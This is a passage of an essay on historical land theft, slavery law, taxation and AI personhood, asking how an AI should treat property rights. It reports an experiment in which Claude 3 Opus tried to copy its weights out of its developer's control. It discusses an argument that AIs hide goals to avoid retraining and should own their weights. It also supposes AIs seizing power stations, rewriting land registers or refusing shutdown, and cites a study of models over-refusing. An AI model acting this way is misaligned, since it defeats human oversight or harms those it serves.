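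The principle is hard to reject. Nozick himself said something similar about the owner of the only water hole in a desert. But it isn't enough to defend present titles. As the philosopher Julio Montero points out, F may become entitled to use the waterhole without coming to own it, whereas the descendants of settlers mostly hold titles that let them keep others out. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that supersession can happen in limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear whether the colonisation of Australia qualifies.

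Simmons thinks old claims shrink but survive. If castaways divide up an island and more people later wash ashore, the first arrivals have to make room, but they keep a claim to a fair share, which should come from the land they held. Luoma and Moore (2024), in *Rectifying Historical Territorial Injustices*, find Simmons unclear about who owns the rest of that land. He sometimes seems to think that the original group still owns it and that the newcomers' urgent needs merely override its rights, and sometimes that the group has lost those rights for good. Luoma and Moore also ask why the people who were robbed should be the only ones to make room, when landholders elsewhere could give something up too.

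Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, separates restitution (returning what was taken) from reparation (making good the harm to the victim). F's need for water in a drought may excuse it from leaving the waterhole it took from G, but F can still owe G an apology and payment for the years before the drought. Waldron has since agreed that changed circumstances don't cancel compensation for the original wrong. A large claim therefore remains wherever the wrongdoer still exists, as a government usually does.

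### Does supersession reward waiting?

If a taker's heirs can gain a right to the land once enough people depend on it, holding on to it looks like a good strategy. Waldron replies that the passage of time alone changes nothing, and that changed circumstances may make the injustice worse. As long as a taking is unjust, he thinks people should stop it or reverse it. The chance that it will become permanent adds to the victims' despair, and so to the case for acting quickly. But once circumstances have changed, he won't deny people what justice now gives them in order to deter other takers, which he compares to hanging an innocent man to frighten the guilty.

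Waldron gives a reasonable answer about what people ought to do, but it leaves an incentive to steal property and hold it until others depend on it. This matters more with AIs than it did with nineteenth-century settlers, because a capable planner could create that dependence on purpose. An AI might illegally seize a region's power stations, connect every hospital to them, and wait until no court could shut them down without killing patients. By Waldron's reasoning, the hospitals should keep their electricity. That doesn't entitle the AI to keep the stations or the profits. A court could protect the patients by having somebody else run the stations, and still take away everything the AI had gained.

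### The price of the Black Hills

In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set aside a large reservation for the Sioux, including the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota. No later treaty could cede any of this land unless three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed it. In 1874 an army expedition confirmed that there was gold in the hills. The government offered $6 million for them, but the Sioux wouldn't sell for less than $70 million.

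President Grant then secretly ordered the army to stop keeping miners out. In 1876 Congress refused to pay for any more food for the Sioux unless they gave up the hills. By then the army had taken many people's weapons and horses, and the Sioux depended on rations to live. Only 10% of the men signed the agreement, but Congress made it law in 1877.

The Sioux couldn't sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost in 1942. Congress set up a commission for such claims in 1946. The commission ruled for the Sioux in 1974, but a court then held that the 1942 judgment barred the constitutional part of their claim. Congress waived that defence in 1978. In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sioux Nation* that the government had taken the hills in 1877 and owed just compensation, with interest.

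The lower court's order, the U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), lists about $17.1 million for the land and rights of way at their 1877 value, interest on that sum at 5% a year, and $450,000 for gold that miners had already removed. With simple interest, the total came to about $106 million by 1980.

Simple interest accrues only on the original sum, so an amount *P* grows to *P*(1 + *rt*) after *t* years at rate *r*. Compound interest also accrues on earlier interest, so *P* grows to *P*(1 + *r*)^*t*. Over the 149 years from 1877 to 2026, the choice makes an enormous difference:

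| Interest | 100 taken in 1877 | $17.1 million taken in 1877 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% simple | 845 | $145 million |
| 2% compound | 1,900 | $327 million |
| 5% compound | 144,000 | $24.6 billion |

The largest figure is 170 times the smallest, although all three start from the same theft and the same valuation. The argument for compounding is that anyone paid in 1877 could have reinvested the interest. But full compounding assumes they would have reinvested all of it for 149 years, which hardly any family or government does. Simple interest assumes the Sioux would never have earned anything on the interest, which favors the government that owed them the money. Choosing how to calculate interest therefore requires an answer to Waldron's question about what people would have done.

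In a paper on how far back restitution should go, the economist Tyler Cowen notes that he has argued for less than full compounding (Cowen, 2002). In 1926 the Supreme Court refused to give the Cherokee compound interest on an older debt. An AI that looks back further cannot avoid setting some limit. If the $17.1 million had been taken in 1677, at 5% compound interest it would now come to about $425 trillion, or three and a half years of the world's output.

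The Sioux tribes refused the money because accepting it would mean selling the hills. The Interior Department invested it for them and has never published the balance. Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale* reports speculation that the money has earned more than $1 billion. Jace Weaver's introduction to Blackmun's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the total above $2 billion.

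The refusal bears on another of Waldron's arguments, that entitlements fade over time. He thinks people's claims to particular things rest largely on the part those things play in their lives, and that this part ends when people have long been without them. The law professor Douglas Sanderson says in an abstract that Waldron's views have become conventional wisdom (Turtle Talk, *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"*, 2011). But the Sioux, who are among the poorest people in the United States, have left a fortune untouched for more than forty years. Although some members have sued for a share, the refusal is strong evidence that their attachment to the land has lasted.

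By June 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota had voted to develop a bill that would return federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). The draft leaves out private land and doesn't settle the treaty claims, according to *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation*, a press release from NDN Collective, an Indigenous organisation that supports the bill. Waldron's argument has much less force against a proposal like this, because returning a national forest would put hardly anyone out of a home, whereas returning the land under Rapid City would displace tens of thousands of people.

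### How the law closes old claims and reopens them

Most legal systems set limitation periods, which are deadlines for bringing a lawsuit. Adverse possession, such as the ten-year rule in Texas, goes further and transfers title to the occupier. Waldron observes that the usual justifications for such rules depend on what tends to happen as time passes. Evidence gets lost, people build their lives around the present arrangement, and an owner who never objects has arguably neglected the property. The argument from neglect hardly fits the Sioux, who for much of the time had no court that would hear them.

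Courts and legislatures have also reopened claims much older than ordinary deadlines allow. In 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia ruled for Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Torres Strait. It held that their title to their islands had survived British annexation, and rejected the idea that Australia had belonged to nobody when the British arrived. But it also held that the government could extinguish native title by granting land to someone else, so homeowners in Sydney kept their houses.

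New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to examine breaches of the 1840 treaty between the Maori and the British Crown, and in 1985 let it hear claims going back to 1840. The tribunal found that the Crown had acted unconscionably in buying most of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu tribe. The Crown paid about £14,750 for 34 million acres, roughly a tenth of a penny an acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. In 1998 the government apologised and agreed to a NZ$170 million settlement. The government generally doesn't use private land to settle such claims, and a time limit has barred new historical claims since 2008.

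Legislators can also lift a deadline for a single claim. A bill in the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 2827* (2025), would let a court hear the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma's claim to Illinois land under an early nineteenth-century treaty, regardless of the statute of limitations.

An AI that obeys existing law would therefore treat some old thefts as settled and others as still open to claims, depending on the country, the victims, and recent legislation. There is some sense in these differences, even though they look arbitrary. *Mabo* and the Waitangi settlements mostly put the burden of redress on governments, which had taken the land or approved its taking, and spared private buyers who had come to rely on their titles.

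### What should an AI do with what it finds?

Suppose the Texas rancher asks an AI to check her title before she borrows against the land. The AI discovers that in 1881 someone used a forged deed to take the ranch from a Tejano family (Texans of Mexican descent). Some of the family's descendants live two counties away and don't know about the forgery. Under Texas law, adverse possession almost certainly ended the family's claim long ago, so the rancher owns the land.

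The AI could act on its discovery, for example by changing the land register if it had access. The case for acting is that courts can fail victims for longer than a lifetime. The Sioux waited 103 years for their final judgment, and the government that had taken the Black Hills also decided when they could sue. If an AI is sure that a theft occurred, waiting for permission may seem like helping to hide it.

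Even an AI that was sure of the theft would have to decide which of perhaps several hundred descendants should benefit, what they would have done with the ranch, how much interest to add, and what to do for a rancher who paid in full. Two AIs, one favouring simple interest and the other compound, could reach amounts that differ by a factor of 170, and each could rewrite the register to match. Both readings of the constraint forbid rewriting the register, but an AI that respected property only for Nozick's reasons might still be inclined to do so.

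The case for disclosure is stronger, because the descendants can't petition a court or a legislature about a theft they have never heard of. AI also weakens one reason for limitation periods, since evidence from 1881 may now be easier to find and check than it was in 1950. Legislators can't decide whether to change the deadlines unless someone tells them what the archives contain.

But publishing everything could do damage. In 1973 Canada's Supreme Court recognised in *Calder* that Indigenous title could still exist, and Luoma and Moore note that this left the legal status of many holdings uncertain. If AIs announced flaws in thousands of Texas titles, lenders might refuse mortgages even on land whose ownership the law had settled. The victims may not want publicity either. Nauman reports that the Oglala Sioux objected when CNN asked the Interior Department for the balance of the Black Hills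 fund. They argued that companies would bargain harder with the tribes if they knew the figure, and that individuals would press for the money to be paid out.

Deferring to courts leaves the decision to a body that can hear both the rancher and the family, and whose ruling both must accept. But the courts may be closed to the victims, as they were to the Sioux before 1920. A legislature, unlike a court or an AI, can reopen a whole class of claims and pay for them from taxes, so that the cost doesn't fall on the current owner.

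Deferring on who owns the land seems right, but it doesn't require silence. The rancher's AI should tell her what it found and refuse to help her lie about it to a lender. Otherwise it would normally keep the discovery confidential, as her lawyer would. An AI working for the descendants could search the same archives, find the same forgery and help them petition the legislature. But the descendants have no reason to order a search, while every buyer and lender does. A public body like the Waitangi Tribunal could run the search for everyone and consult the families before publishing the results.

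## Should an AI uphold property law that is unjust or about to change?

Unlike the forger who took the Texas ranch in 1881, a Texan who bought a person in 1855 didn't break the law of his time. Slave owners could sell people, mortgage them and leave them to heirs, and the courts protected these rights as they protected rights in land. An AI that respected existing property rights in 1855 would have had to respect slave owners' rights too.

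### What the law demanded of bystanders

The U.S. *Fugitive Slave Act* of 1850 let slave owners or their agents seize people who had escaped to another state, with or without a warrant. A federal commissioner then heard the case. The owner could prove the claim with a sworn statement, but the alleged fugitive couldn't testify. The owner paid the commissioner $10 for sending the person back and $5 for letting them go.

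Officers could summon bystanders, and the Act commanded "all good citizens" to assist when called. Anyone who hid a fugitive or aided an escape faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison, and owed the owner another $1,000 for each person lost. A marshal whose prisoner escaped owed the owner that person's full value, even if he had no part in the escape.

Suppose a railway in Ohio had used an AI to sell tickets and keep passenger lists. On the titles reading, the AI couldn't knowingly have sold a ticket to Canada to a woman who had escaped slavery in Kentucky, since that would have helped deprive her owner of property. But it could have left her alone. On the system reading, it would also have had to search its lists for her if a marshal demanded help. The system reading has crueller results because it turns a constraint on what an AI may do into an order to act whenever the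 law requires action.

People often disobeyed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. In February 1851 a crowd in Boston pulled Shadrach Minkins out of a federal courtroom, and he reached Canada. Prosecutors charged several of the rescuers, but no jury convicted any of them. A law-following AI in every ticket office would have made the Act far more effective. Kolt warns that AIs could bring about "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities detect and punish every breach, and that this could end civil disobedience. It could also stop people from challenging a law in court, if the punishment came before the hearing.

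Interpreting the constraint as a duty to protect existing titles works less well once the law changes. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 without compensating owners. An AI committed to the titles of 1860 would still have had to refuse to help free enslaved people.

An AI that follows the law in force can also do great harm just before that law changes. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780 that kept existing slaves in slavery but promised eventual freedom to children born later. Some owners responded by sending pregnant women out of the state so that their children would be born as slaves. Legislators banned this in 1788, but until then an AI could have arranged such a journey while obeying the letter of the law.

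### One country's owner is another's thief

According to a passage on the political website Isocracy, freeing a slave in eighteenth-century America was legally theft. Nazi law allowed officials to seize the property of deported Jews. The Nazis also forced Jewish owners to sell homes and businesses cheaply to other Germans, a policy they called "Aryanisation", and the buyers' deeds were valid under German law.

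In 1947 the American military government in Germany reversed this. If a Jewish owner had sold a house after September 1935, the buyer generally had to return it unless he could prove that the sale would have happened on much the same terms without the Nazis. Later buyers could lose the house even if they had known nothing about its history. In the Picasso case, the New York court instead put the burden on the Leffmanns' heirs, expecting them to show that the buyers themselves had applied the pressure. An AI that kept Munich's land register and followed the law in force at the time would have protected the buyer in 1943 and helped to evict him in 1948.

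Countries can also disagree about ownership at the same time. When someone escaped slavery in Georgia in 1855, Georgia law still treated them as property, the owner could reclaim them in Ohio, and they were free in Canada. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists several places whose law might govern an AI: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects live. If the law of the developer's location applied, a Georgia company's AI could have enforced slave law in Canada. Companies could choose whichever law suited them by renting servers in that country if the servers' location decided which law applied.

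Courts usually decide who owns a thing by the law of the place where it was when it changed hands. Thieves took a collection of Japanese carvings from William Winkworth's home in England, and an Italian collector who knew nothing of the theft bought them in Italy. When the carvings came back to London for auction, an English judge ruled that Italian law decided who owned them. If an AI followed the same rule, a company couldn't change which law applies by moving its servers.

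The rule has an exception for appalling laws. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, seized ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft and passed a decree giving them to Iraqi Airways. Because the planes were in Iraq, Iraqi law would normally have decided who owned them. In 2002 Britain's highest court refused to recognise the decree because it flagrantly breached international law. An AI managing aircraft leases in 1991 would have had to reach that conclusion before the court had ruled.

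### Is there any property before tax?

Taxation is harder to judge than slavery or Aryanisation, because people disagree about whether it takes anything that belongs to the taxpayer. Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The myth of ownership*, describe private property as a legal convention that the tax system partly defines. In their view, someone who earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 in tax is mistaken if she thinks the state has taken $30,000 of her money. Without taxes there would hardly be any courts to enforce her employment contract or police to protect her bank, so she wouldn't have had the $100,000 without the state. To object to the tax, they argue, she has to show that the whole system of property and tax is unfair. Murphy's *Taxes, Property, Justice* concludes that it is meaningless to ask whether a just tax is flat or progressive without looking at that larger system.

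Libertarians reply that this would justify too much. A critic in the Mises Review imagines a government that bans libertarian writing and tells protesters that they have lost nothing, because "free speech" is only a legal category. In *Is Taxation Theft?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer describes a visitor who takes a spear that a hermit made for himself. This looks like stealing even though no government gave the hermit any rights. Huemer adds that if the law created moral rights, a slave who escaped would be wronging the master.

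The example of the hermit's spear is a good objection to the claim that all property comes from law. The example of the escaped slave is weaker, because Murphy and Nagel think a legal entitlement has moral force only if the system behind it is fair, and slavery was plainly unfair.

Marmor (2005), in *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income*, separates these two claims. He rejects the idea that property law must include taxes, since a state could fund itself from oil. But he agrees that people's moral claim to their income depends on the fairness of the whole system. Even if a worker has a natural right to the value her labour adds, we cannot say how much that is without assuming fair prices and fair bargaining. His version is more convincing, and it still allows the hermit to own his spear.

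*Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* argues that taxation as such doesn't infringe anyone's property but excessive taxation does, because property conventions have a moral purpose that sets standards for what owners should be able to keep. That is plausible, but an AI would still need to know how much taxation is excessive.

### Two AIs and a wealth tax

Suppose a company founder holds $50 billion in shares in December 2026, and Congress later passes a yearly tax of 2% on very large fortunes. The first bill is about $1 billion. After 30 years the founder has 0.98^30, or about 55%, of what the shares would otherwise have been worth. The two readings of the constraint give opposite instructions:

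| The AI works for | System reading | Titles reading, dated December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Work out the bill and pay it, or challenge the tax in court | Free to hide the shares, since this takes no one else's holdings |
| The tax office | Collect the tax unless a court strikes it down | Refuse, since collecting would take what the founder held |

The titles reading depends on a clear line between the founder's property and the tax system, and Murphy and Nagel argue that there isn't one. In 2026 the founder owned the shares subject to Congress's power to tax, so in Hohfeld's terms the founder had a liability to taxation, not an immunity from it. If the AI preserves everything about the founder's legal position in 2026, it preserves that liability too, and the new tax takes nothing the founder was entitled to keep. To block the tax, the AI would have to give the founder a protection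 that the law of 2026 didn't provide.

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner. A similar compromise would let an AI help to change who owns what as long as nobody ended up poorer. This would work for a road across the rancher's land but not for a wealth tax, because repaying the founder's $1 billion would cancel the tax.

Compensation also assumes that the owner deserved the property. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. In the United States, by contrast, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids any payment for the loss of a slave.

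### Can democracies correct their own mistakes?

The system reading depends on governments improving bad laws. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) argues that they generally will. It defends markets under democratic government as the best institutions, even for a far future with advanced AI and settlements in space. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. People who lose one election can accept the result because they may win the next. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis partly because he didn't foresee the welfare state, and Goldstein and Salib think people who now predict disaster from AI are making a similar mistake.

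Goldstein and Salib apply this to the fear that governments will neglect citizens whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states. Goldstein and Salib answer that the theory behind this comparison is about states that draw their income from abroad and need few people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AIs would still depend on their owners to pay. If one company owned all the AI, voters could seize the company and share out its wealth. Growth would suffer, but Goldstein and Salib think the arrangement would be stable because only a small minority would lose by it.

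This argument is surprising in a defence of property because it relies on expropriation to correct the mistake. An AI following the titles reading would prevent that correction, while one following the system reading could carry it out if the courts allowed it.

American slavery is evidence against this optimism. The United States held regular elections for more than seventy years without ending slavery, and ended it only through a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The people who suffered most couldn't vote, so voters had much less reason to notice that anything was wrong.

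AI could also make unjust property law harder to correct where everyone can vote. Goldstein and Salib use a model in which the rich extend the vote because the poor might revolt. Promising higher taxes on the rich isn't enough to prevent a revolt, since the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed, whereas the right to vote is hard to take back. If AI police made revolt impossible, the rich would no longer have this reason to share power or keep sharing it. Goldstein and Salib reply, much as Trammell and Patel do, that new technology might also arm citizens. They add that poor AIs with their own goals might demand redistribution too. But AIs that wanted more computing power for themselves would have no obvious reason to demand pensions for humans.

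Goldstein and Salib's answer about ownership depends on timing. If governments redistribute early, many people will own some AI, and the government will need their cooperation. If governments wait until ownership is concentrated, somebody will have to enforce the redistribution against a company whose AIs may be running the tax office. Goldstein and Salib think elections and the separation of powers make it unlikely that any single institution would become so dominant. That is more reassuring about the next ten years than about the far future, which their argument is meant to cover.

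To stop anyone from winning elections by copying AI voters, Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that follow a particular person's orders, capping AIs' share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs may copy themselves. Many of these rules would have to go into the constitution, where mistakes are hardest to correct because an ordinary majority can't change it.

### When the property is an AI

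AIs are currently property. A company owns its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model. If an AI ever has the moral standing of a person, respecting existing property rights will include respecting a company's ownership of that AI.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that nobody should build a safe and aligned AI with humanlike moral standing. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. A safe and aligned AI can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression, and he thinks anything with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.

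Schwitzgebel expects people to answer that such an AI could be perfectly happy. His main example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve the child who owns her. He thinks her makers wronged her by leaving her unable to value herself as an equal. He also describes parents who have a child, planning to give it nine happy years and then kill it painlessly to save money. The child might prefer that life to none, but the parents still act wrongly. He admits that a classical utilitarian, who cares only about the total of pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree.

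His argument counts against rules that make an AI someone's property, but not against rules that protect the AI as well as bind it, which are compatible with treating it as an equal. He describes a custodian at his university who likes his job, reads in the evenings and rides a motorcycle at weekends. An AI with the same self-respect would leave other people's property alone and refuse to hand over its own.

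Schwitzgebel thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for working out which AIs have this standing. He therefore thinks developers should make AIs safe and aligned only if they know the AIs lack it, unless there is no other way to save humanity. Many developers believe unaligned AI could destroy humanity, so they could claim this exception for almost anything they build.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from self-interest, without assuming that AIs are conscious. Like Barnett, she thinks an AI that expects retraining or deletion will hide any goals its developer would dislike. She cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of the company's control, which in legal terms was an attempt to steal itself, like that of Huemer's escaping slave. In one setting, the model tried this 35% to 80% of the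 time when it had the chance, compared with 0.5% when it had been told nothing about the new training.

Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between people and AIs under which deleting an AI would be a crime and AIs would own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and answer for any harm they did. She compares companies' objections to those of slave owners, whose legal ownership of people was not evidence about whether those people were persons.

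She calls permanent control "a guaranteed failure", which goes well beyond her evidence. In the experiment, one model sometimes tried to escape under conditions that researchers had set up, but this doesn't show that better training or security must fail. Her plan would also do little to restrain an AI strong enough to ignore the contract.

Her contract would raise the problem of compensation again, because giving an AI its weights means taking a valuable asset from the company that made it. Paying the company would repeat Britain's 1833 compensation of slaveholders if the AI is a person, and paying nothing would be confiscation if it isn't. Legislators could avoid this dilemma by applying the rule only to future models, so developers would know before building one that they might not own it. Pennsylvania's similar approach to abolition left people who were already enslaved in slavery for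 decades. The delay would be much shorter with AI because companies replace their models so often, but any existing models that are persons would still remain property.

### Refuse, or judge the law?

An AI could refuse to take part in a grave injustice without resisting the law in other ways. In the Ohio ticket office, it would openly decline to search the passenger lists and let the marshals search them. It wouldn't forge papers, warn the fugitive or lock the marshals out. This limits the harm if the AI's moral judgment is wrong, because people can still do what it refuses to do.

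But refusing to help either side can favour the stronger one. The slave catchers had marshals and courts, while the fugitive had only whatever help bystanders would give her. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that current models mostly refuse people in her position. The study used 1,290 requests, written with the help of an AI, for ways around rules set by authorities such as governments, employers and landlords. Apart from a control group, the rules were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority to make them, or had a good reason for an exception. Across 18 model versions, the AIs refused 75.4% of these requests. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still didn't help.

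The test used only cases in which the injustice should be obvious to a moderate reader, and the models could take the facts as given. A model in actual use can't easily check whether a landlord's rule is as discriminatory as a tenant claims, so some caution is reasonable. But when a journalist asks how to get around a dictator's censors, the model should do more than express sympathy and refuse.

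Refusal also becomes a form of power when one model does many jobs. If a thousand human clerks dislike a tax, some will refuse to collect it, but most will keep collecting it. Kolt points out that a handful of models may power most legal AIs, so their decisions would be closely correlated. If copies of one model staffed every tax office and refused to collect a wealth tax because they considered it theft, they would in effect have repealed it.

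The alternative is to give the AI a test for which laws deserve obedience. *Legal Alignment* says that a well-aligned AI clearly won't comply with laws supporting slavery or genocide, but calls other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. It warns that an AI that chooses which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, and suggests falling back on international human rights. Those rights clearly rule out slavery but protect property only vaguely. The Universal Declaration of 1948 says that nobody may be "arbitrarily" deprived of property, and the two main treaties of 1966 contain no general right to it because governments couldn't agree on one.

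German courts have used a narrower test. The legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch argued in 1946 that judges should apply even unjust laws unless the injustice is intolerable. In 1968 West Germany's constitutional court used similar reasoning to hold that a 1941 decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship had never been valid law. The injustice must be extreme to count as intolerable, but somebody has to decide which laws qualify. A test written by the leading judges of 1859 would have approved the Fugitive Slave Act, which the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld that year after Wisconsin's highest court had found it unconstitutional.

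A procedural test requires less agreement about justice. A law passes if the people who stand to lose could vote on it, speak in court and get an impartial judge. The 1850 Act fails because the fugitive couldn't testify and the commissioner earned twice as much for sending her back as for freeing her. The Nazi decrees also fail. A wealth tax passes because the founder can vote, sue and hire good lawyers. But a majority can follow every procedure and still treat a minority terribly, so the test is better at identifying some laws an AI should refuse to help enforce than at showing that the rest are just.

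By this test, the law that makes an AI property is suspect too, because an AI can't go to court over whether it is a person. An AI that concluded this might refuse to let its owner shut it down, and if it were wrong about being a person, people would have lost control of a machine for no good reason. It would be safer for a human to bring the case. James Somerset's English godparents did this for him in late 1771, while his owner held him on a ship bound for Jamaica, and in June 1772 the judge set him free.

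## Who owns new kinds of things that the law did not foresee?

When a technology creates a kind of thing that nobody has owned before, there are no existing property rights in it. An AI told to respect existing rights may therefore take it, and so may anyone else who gets there in time. A gap in the law usually helps the stronger side. Somerset's case was an exception, because Lord Mansfield freed him after finding no English law that let an owner force a slave out of the country.

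Sooner or later somebody asks a court or a legislature to decide who owns it. They usually reach for one of three old rules.

### Foxes, calves and licences

The rule of first possession gives an unowned thing to the first person to take control of it. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox across waste land in New York when a man named Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won, but in *Pierson v. Post* (1805) New York's Supreme Court of Judicature reversed the judgment because chasing the fox did not make it his. Post would have had to trap it, or at least wound it mortally and keep up the chase. The majority chose this rule "for the sake of certainty", reasoning that letting people sue over foxes they had only seen or chased would cause many quarrels.

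Judge Livingston dissented, asking who would keep a pack of hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end of a long day's hunt. Farmers were better off with fewer foxes, so he thought the law should reward people for chasing them. He would have preferred to leave the question to sportsmen, who already had customs about it.

Texas's rule of capture applies the same idea to groundwater, with the same advantage to whoever is quicker.

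Under the rule of accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it came from, so the owner of a cow also owns her calf. The rule is harder to apply when somebody else adds most of the value. In *Wetherbee v. Green*, a Michigan case from 1871, a man who believed he had permission cut down trees worth about $25 and made them into barrel hoops worth about $700. The court held that he could keep the hoops and pay for the wood if his mistake was honest, though a deliberate thief would have lost the hoops.

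The state can also allocate the new thing itself, by licence, sale or lottery, or keep it open to the public.

These rules can assign the same thing to different owners. Suppose a company's AI designs a new drug after reading a million scientific papers. Under first possession, the drug belongs to whoever gets hold of the formula first. Under accession, it belongs to the owner of the AI, or perhaps to the owners of the papers, depending on which counts as the property that produced the drug. Under state allocation, it belongs to whoever the legislature chooses.

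### The chicken farm under the flight path

Lawyers had repeated for centuries that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. Judges had applied this maxim to things like overhanging walls, but those cases left open whether it applied a mile up. The question hardly mattered until people could fly. If the maxim did apply at that height, an airline would need permission from every landowner under its route. Suppose a route crosses 1,000 farms and each farmer is 99% likely to give permission. The chance that they all do is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

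People flew aeroplanes for more than twenty years before Congress addressed their right to fly over private land. In 1926 it created a public right to fly above a minimum safe altitude, which regulators later set at 500 feet for airlines in daytime. Congress paid landowners nothing for the upper air.

The Causby family kept chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 American military planes, including heavy bombers, began using the airport. The approach to one runway passed 83 feet above the farm and 18 feet above its tallest tree. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and the family gave up the business.

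The Causbys sued, and in 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Causby* in their favour, by five votes to two according to Smithsonian Magazine. It held that the old maxim "has no place in the modern world", because otherwise every flight across the country would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. But it also held that landowners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air, or they couldn't put up buildings, plant trees or run fences. The flights were so low and frequent that the government had in effect taken part of the farm, so it owed compensation. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to establish what the government had taken.

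So landowners kept the airspace they were using and lost the airspace that had become valuable to other people. That was probably the best outcome for everyone, including the Causbys, but an AI in 1920 couldn't have reached it by looking up who owned the airspace.

### From open airwaves to auctions

Under a 1912 law, American radio stations needed a licence, but the government had to give one to almost any citizen who applied. In 1926 a court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, couldn't hold stations to particular frequencies either. Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, and many drowned each other out.

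In November 1926 a Chicago judge applied the rule of first possession and ordered a newcomer to stay away from the frequency of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, which had built up an audience there. Congress didn't want stations to acquire property in this way. In December it required them to sign a waiver of any claim to own their frequencies, and in 1927 it set up a commission to hand out licences in the public interest, without charging stations for the frequencies.

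In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the commission was unnecessary. He thought the chaos had come from a lack of property rights, and that the same thing would happen to farmland if anybody could plant crops anywhere. He proposed that the government sell frequencies and let the buyers trade them. When he presented this plan to the regulators, one of them asked if it was all a big joke. Coase compared the problem to that of a newly discovered cave. The law determines whether the cave belongs to its discoverer, the owner of the entrance or the owner of the land above, but this only settles whom to pay for using it. Whether the cave is then used to store bank records or grow mushrooms depends on who offers the most for it.

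His argument assumes that bargaining takes little time or money, which wouldn't have been true with 1,000 farmers under a flight path. It also covers only how people use the cave, not who gets rich from it. In the 1980s the government gave away mobile phone licences by lottery, and one group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod to a telephone company for $41 million. The company ended up running the network, as Coase would have predicted, but the money went to people who had done little more than apply. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and one that ended in 2021 raised about $81 billion for the public.

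### When is a thing worth owning?

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that property rights arise when the gain from having them becomes greater than the cost of setting them up and enforcing them.

His main example was the Innu people of Labrador. When families hunted beaver only for their own needs, open hunting did little harm. European traders then made the furs much more valuable, so people hunted more, and nobody had much reason to spare a beaver that a neighbour would trap the next day. Families began to mark out their own hunting territories. This was practical because beavers stay close to home. On the Great Plains, the animals wandered so far that policing a private territory would have taken more effort than it was worth.

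AI could raise *B* by creating valuable new things, and it could also lower *C*. Suppose a photographer could earn $2 a year by charging for every use of a picture, but finding those uses would cost $50, so she doesn't charge. If an AI could find them all for ten cents, she would. On Demsetz's theory, many things that people now share freely could therefore acquire owners.

Demsetz doesn't say who those owners will be. Labrador's beavers might have survived equally well if one man had owned them all and hired everyone else to trap them. Demsetz compares total gain with total cost, and the total gain can be the same whether one family collects it or a hundred do. He also says little about how people get from open use to ownership. Somebody has to draw the boundaries and persuade the others to accept them, and the people most willing to do so are those who expect to gain the most.

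### Seven million books

Copyright gives authors a right to control copies of their books, but the Congress that passed the current American statute in 1976 wasn't thinking about training AI. The statute allows "fair use" without permission. To decide whether a use is fair, courts look at its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

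The Northern District of California's order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) recounts how Anthropic copied books. The company was founded in January 2021, and by the end of February a co-founder had downloaded 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. Anthropic added at least five million pirated copies that June and two million more in July 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying print books, mostly second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut the books from their bindings, scanned them and threw them away. No court had yet decided whether training an AI on books was lawful. Three authors sued in August 2024.

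In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, he compared the training to an aspiring writer learning from many books. He also allowed the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, but not the permanent library of pirated ones. He declined to count two possible harms to authors: large numbers of competing books written with AI, and the loss of fees they might have charged for training licences.

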